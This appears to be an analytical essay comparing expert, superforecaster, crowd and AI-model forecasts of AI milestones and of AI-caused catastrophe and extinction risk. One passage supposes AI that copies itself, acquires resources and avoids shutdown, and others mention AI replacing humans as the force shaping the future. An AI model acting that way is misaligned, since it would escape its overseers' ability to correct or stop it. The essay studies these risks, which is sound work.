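
### Why the same survey looked right in 2016 and wrong in 2022

The AI Impacts survey has the longest record of any source here, because its respondents have been predicting when AI will reach specific milestones since 2016. Several years later, the writer Scott Alexander checked 32 of these milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year.

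The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones had been reached by the time Alexander checked, all earlier than the respondents had predicted. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early. Three had already happened before the survey, including a poker program that beat top professionals in 2019, which the respondents expected in 2027. Those questions may have misled them, since people don't expect a survey about the future to include past events. But ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, and the respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

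Alexander suggests that respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current year. If they always placed a "hard but not impossible" task six years away, they would say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then reached the milestone in 2023, the same habit would have produced one answer that was off by one year and another that was off by five.

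The dates partly fit this explanation. The median milestone date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. It would not have moved if respondents had held to fixed dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always predicted the same number of years ahead. The success of the 2016 survey may therefore owe a good deal to luck, and it doesn't show that AI researchers can reliably predict when milestones will be reached.

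The 2023 respondents seem to have done better on nearer targets. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment website from scratch, or to download and fine-tune a language model without help. Even if AI could do both by 2026, the error would be small compared with the errors made in 2022.

### Open crowds

The evidence on Metaculus is older and comes from a set of forecasts on AI progress that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned from the site in 2019, with prize money. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress.

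The forecasts weren't very accurate. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range of answers. On a scale where that even spread scores zero and higher is better, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. Questions with more forecasters didn't get more accurate forecasts, perhaps because every question had at least 25.

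The forecasters on an earlier and smaller set of AI questions, a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, had a much better average of 1.77. This doesn't show that a selected group does better than an open crowd, because they answered different questions, which may have been easier.

Other analyses from the same period also found that Metaculus did better than chance on AI but worse than on other subjects. That could mean that AI is harder to forecast or that the site's AI questions were harder than its others. Most of the forecasts in Prieto's analysis also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are little evidence of whether the community prediction has been accurate since, and they offer little support for its much earlier AGI date.

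In a more recent test of an open crowd, the AI Digest invited its newsletter readers and followers on X to forecast the year ahead. The survey ran around the start of 2025, and 421 people took part. They were not a representative sample. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most had worked on or studied AI, but few had more than five years' experience. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

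| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
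| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This is an impressive record on benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about the end of 2025. Todd, forecasting several months later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel.

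The survey respondents' revenue forecast was about half of the companies' actual revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and Epoch AI estimates that the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected public concern to rise far more than it did. Test scores were apparently easier to forecast than the responses of customers and voters to the technology.

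Respondents in this crowd who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. These results don't support the idea that the crowd did well on benchmarks because many of its members expect AGI soon.

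## Whose estimates of catastrophic risk deserve more weight

In spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same date for AGI. In 2022, XPT's experts and superforecasters were much further apart on whether AI would cause mass deaths. XPT's organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute gives the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

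| AI causes this by | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. For extinction by 2030 the ratio was 200, though both groups' estimates were tiny.

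XPT's experts were no more worried than its superforecasters about some risks. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, points out that the two groups gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a long record to work from.

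### Four months of debate

The organisers hoped that argument would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners got cash.

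Debate during the tournament did little to bring the two groups together. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. That cut the gap in percentage points by about half, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger puts little weight even on this narrowing, because news about AI safety during the tournament may have moved the experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially moved the other. Some of the exchanges were poor. Karger remembers an expert citing the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replying that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

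The organisers also needed to reward careful answers to questions that nobody can score for decades. They used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what others will say. Each participant gave a personal estimate, then predicted the estimates of the superforecasters and the experts. The rewards depended on these predictions, but the published medians come mainly from the personal estimates.

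The idea is that someone who expects a group to reason well will best predict the group's answer by working out the right one. Karger's team had tried this with 1,500 members of the public on short-run questions. People rewarded for matching superforecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right, and both were more accurate than people with no reward.

In XPT, the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, below the figure for superforecasters as a whole, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, and they were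 no better than the experts at predicting the experts.

### What AI researchers say in a survey

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked a much larger group of researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities.

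The median was 10% among other respondents, whose version of the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The difference between 5% and 10% is therefore better evidence of how wording affects answers than of how risky AI is.

The survey's 5% is close to the 3% from XPT's AI experts, but the survey question had no deadline and included outcomes in which everyone survives without any power. Both differences should raise the answer, so the surveyed researchers may have been no more worried about extinction itself than XPT's AI experts, and possibly less.

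### Two arguments that need the same missing step

The case for the superforecasters goes like this:

1. Superforecasters are more accurate than experts on short-run questions.
2. People who are more accurate on short-run questions are also more accurate about long-run risk.
3. So the superforecasters' lower estimates deserve more weight.

The case for the experts has the same form:

1. AI experts foresaw AI progress better than superforecasters did.
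2. People who foresee AI progress better also judge the risk from AI better.
3. So the experts' higher estimates deserve more weight.

The superforecasters' first premise fails in the XPT, where the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known outcomes. The experts' first premise has better support, though their lead on AI comes almost entirely from one surprising result.

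Both arguments hold only if skill on questions that resolve within a few years carries over to a question about 2100. Before XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the most direct check so far, comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

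The accurate participants leaned towards neither low nor high estimates, so even if skill carries over, their accuracy gives no reason to choose between 0.38% and 3%. This result doesn't rule out that skill carries over. XPT's participants answered questions on topics from bioweapons to hydrogen, so their scores are a poor measure of skill at judging AI in particular. Karger had also found, before the scoring, that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made very similar forecasts for the next two years, so the outcomes of those years can't show which group is right about the next eighty.

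The experts' second premise has another weakness, because knowing how capable AI will become doesn't settle what happens afterwards. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, not only AI. But it suggests that superforecasters would still put the risk at about a sixth of the experts' figure if they accepted an earlier date for AGI.

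The groups also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. AI experts gave this a 25% chance, and superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%. Much of the dispute is about how quickly AI would change the world and how well governments and companies would respond, and a machine learning researcher has no obvious advantage in judging either.

### Who becomes an expert

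People who are already afraid of AI may be more likely to make a career of studying its risks. If so, the expert median partly reflects who entered the field. Selection can move these estimates a long way. At a public event at Harvard on AI existential risk, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was in the 40–60% band. The wording differed slightly from the survey's and the event took place more than two years later, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also attributes the gap between the audience and the survey respondents to people choosing to attend.

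Some experts become worried because of what they learn, so their worry isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Superforecasters select themselves too. Three told Karger that they wouldn't join the XPT because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger adds that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them.

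These effects would bias the expert median in different directions, and nobody has measured them. But so many of XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism that an upward bias seems more likely than a downward one.

### Would superforecasters agree if they knew more?

Superforecasters may give low estimates because they don't know enough about AI. They may also rely too heavily on *base rates*, meaning how often similar things have happened, even though nothing like advanced AI has existed before. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism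 community and staff of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder.

Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and by the end could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. If the superforecasters' low estimates were due to ignorance of the arguments, they should have risen more after 80 hours.

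The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The institute estimated how much each answer would narrow the gap, allowing for how likely that answer was. It expected the answer to one of the best questions to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of more than twenty.

One question illustrates why the expected change is so small. The sceptics gave only about a 1% chance that METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They therefore expected to hold nearly the same view in 2030, even though such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

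Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median year was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%, so much of the disagreement about 2100 is about timing.

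Base rates don't clearly favour the sceptics either. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Most of the argument is about which precedent to use. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. A commenter on the institute's post replied that anyone predicting a break with history needs a longer argument than someone predicting more of the same, so the length of an argument may be little evidence of how its author reasons. That is fair, but each extra step still adds a chance of error.

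### Very small probabilities

Few people have much practice telling a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in a million chance. Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. The team then showed the same people a list of rare events with known odds and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

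The second answer isn't obviously better. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people just picked the lowest remaining figure, as if it simply meant "very unlikely". A list of known odds can also help. In the interview, Rodriguez first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting at less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she said 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

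Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect because the experts had already thought about their estimates and superforecasters are used to probabilities. XPT's superforecasters were at least willing to use very small numbers, putting extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. But nobody had repeated the experiment on either group by the time of Karger's interview. Until someone does, the absolute size of both groups' estimates is less certain than the finding that the experts' estimates are higher.

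### Karger's advice

In 2024, before the institute had scored XPT's questions, Karger declined to say which group deserved more weight. He also warned against averaging the two groups' estimates, because the truth may lie above or below both.

Karger recommends trying a decision with each group's number. If the decision stays the same, it doesn't matter which group one believes. Someone who wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 below 5% would need to act if they believed the experts' 12%, but not if they believed the superforecasters' 2%. Because that decision depends on which group they believe, he thinks they should be correspondingly unsure about it.

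Some decisions don't depend on whose estimates get more weight. When XPT's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different threats, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they were asked, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on prevention.

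### Different experts, lower estimates

LEAP's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, shows how much the choice of experts can matter. The panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, using XPT's threshold of 10% of the population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their overall estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

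| LEAP experts: AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. LEAP's experts put it at 5%, even though AI had advanced faster between the two studies than XPT's participants had expected. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate was 2.13%, so using LEAP's experts instead of XPT's shrinks the gap between experts and superforecasters by about 70%, from about 10 percentage points to about 3.

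This suggests that recruitment explains much of the difference, since LEAP drew its experts from a much wider pool. Experts may also have become less worried since 2022, and the two studies can't rule that out because they surveyed different people. Still, the 12% estimate shouldn't be treated as the view of AI experts in general, because a broader panel's estimate was less than half as high.

Superforecasters are sometimes more worried than experts. LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Both superforecasters and experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical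 infrastructure.

A catastrophe on LEAP's definition would kill about 800 million people, so a forecaster can think a serious accident likely and a catastrophe very unlikely. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything reached that scale. In XPT, teams with low estimates had argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard in practice, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would fight back. Teams with high estimates answered that AI might need to succeed only once. Neither group's record of forecasting benchmarks or elections helps much in judging which of them is right.

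### Forecasts made by AI

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It takes the median of four models' forecasts, which at launch came from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The median chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. All four models came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share more of their errors than four people would.

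The institute takes these figures seriously because in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. But ForecastBench can only score questions whose answers become known, so the result is evidence of skill at that kind of question. Using it to support an estimate for 2100 assumes that this skill carries over to long-range questions, which nobody has shown for human forecasters.

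AI models also learn from text that includes published estimates of AI risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models' 10% estimate is twice the researchers' median, so they weren't simply repeating that figure, but they may have been repeating a mixture of what people have written. The dashboard's 12.3% is almost exactly what XPT's AI experts estimated in 2022, and the models could have reached it by reasoning, imitation or chance.

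The models' figure is also nearly six times the 2.13% that XPT's superforecasters gave. The superforecasters answered four years earlier, so new information may explain some of the difference. But a gap that wide would be surprising if similar accuracy on short-run questions led forecasters to similar views of long-run risk.
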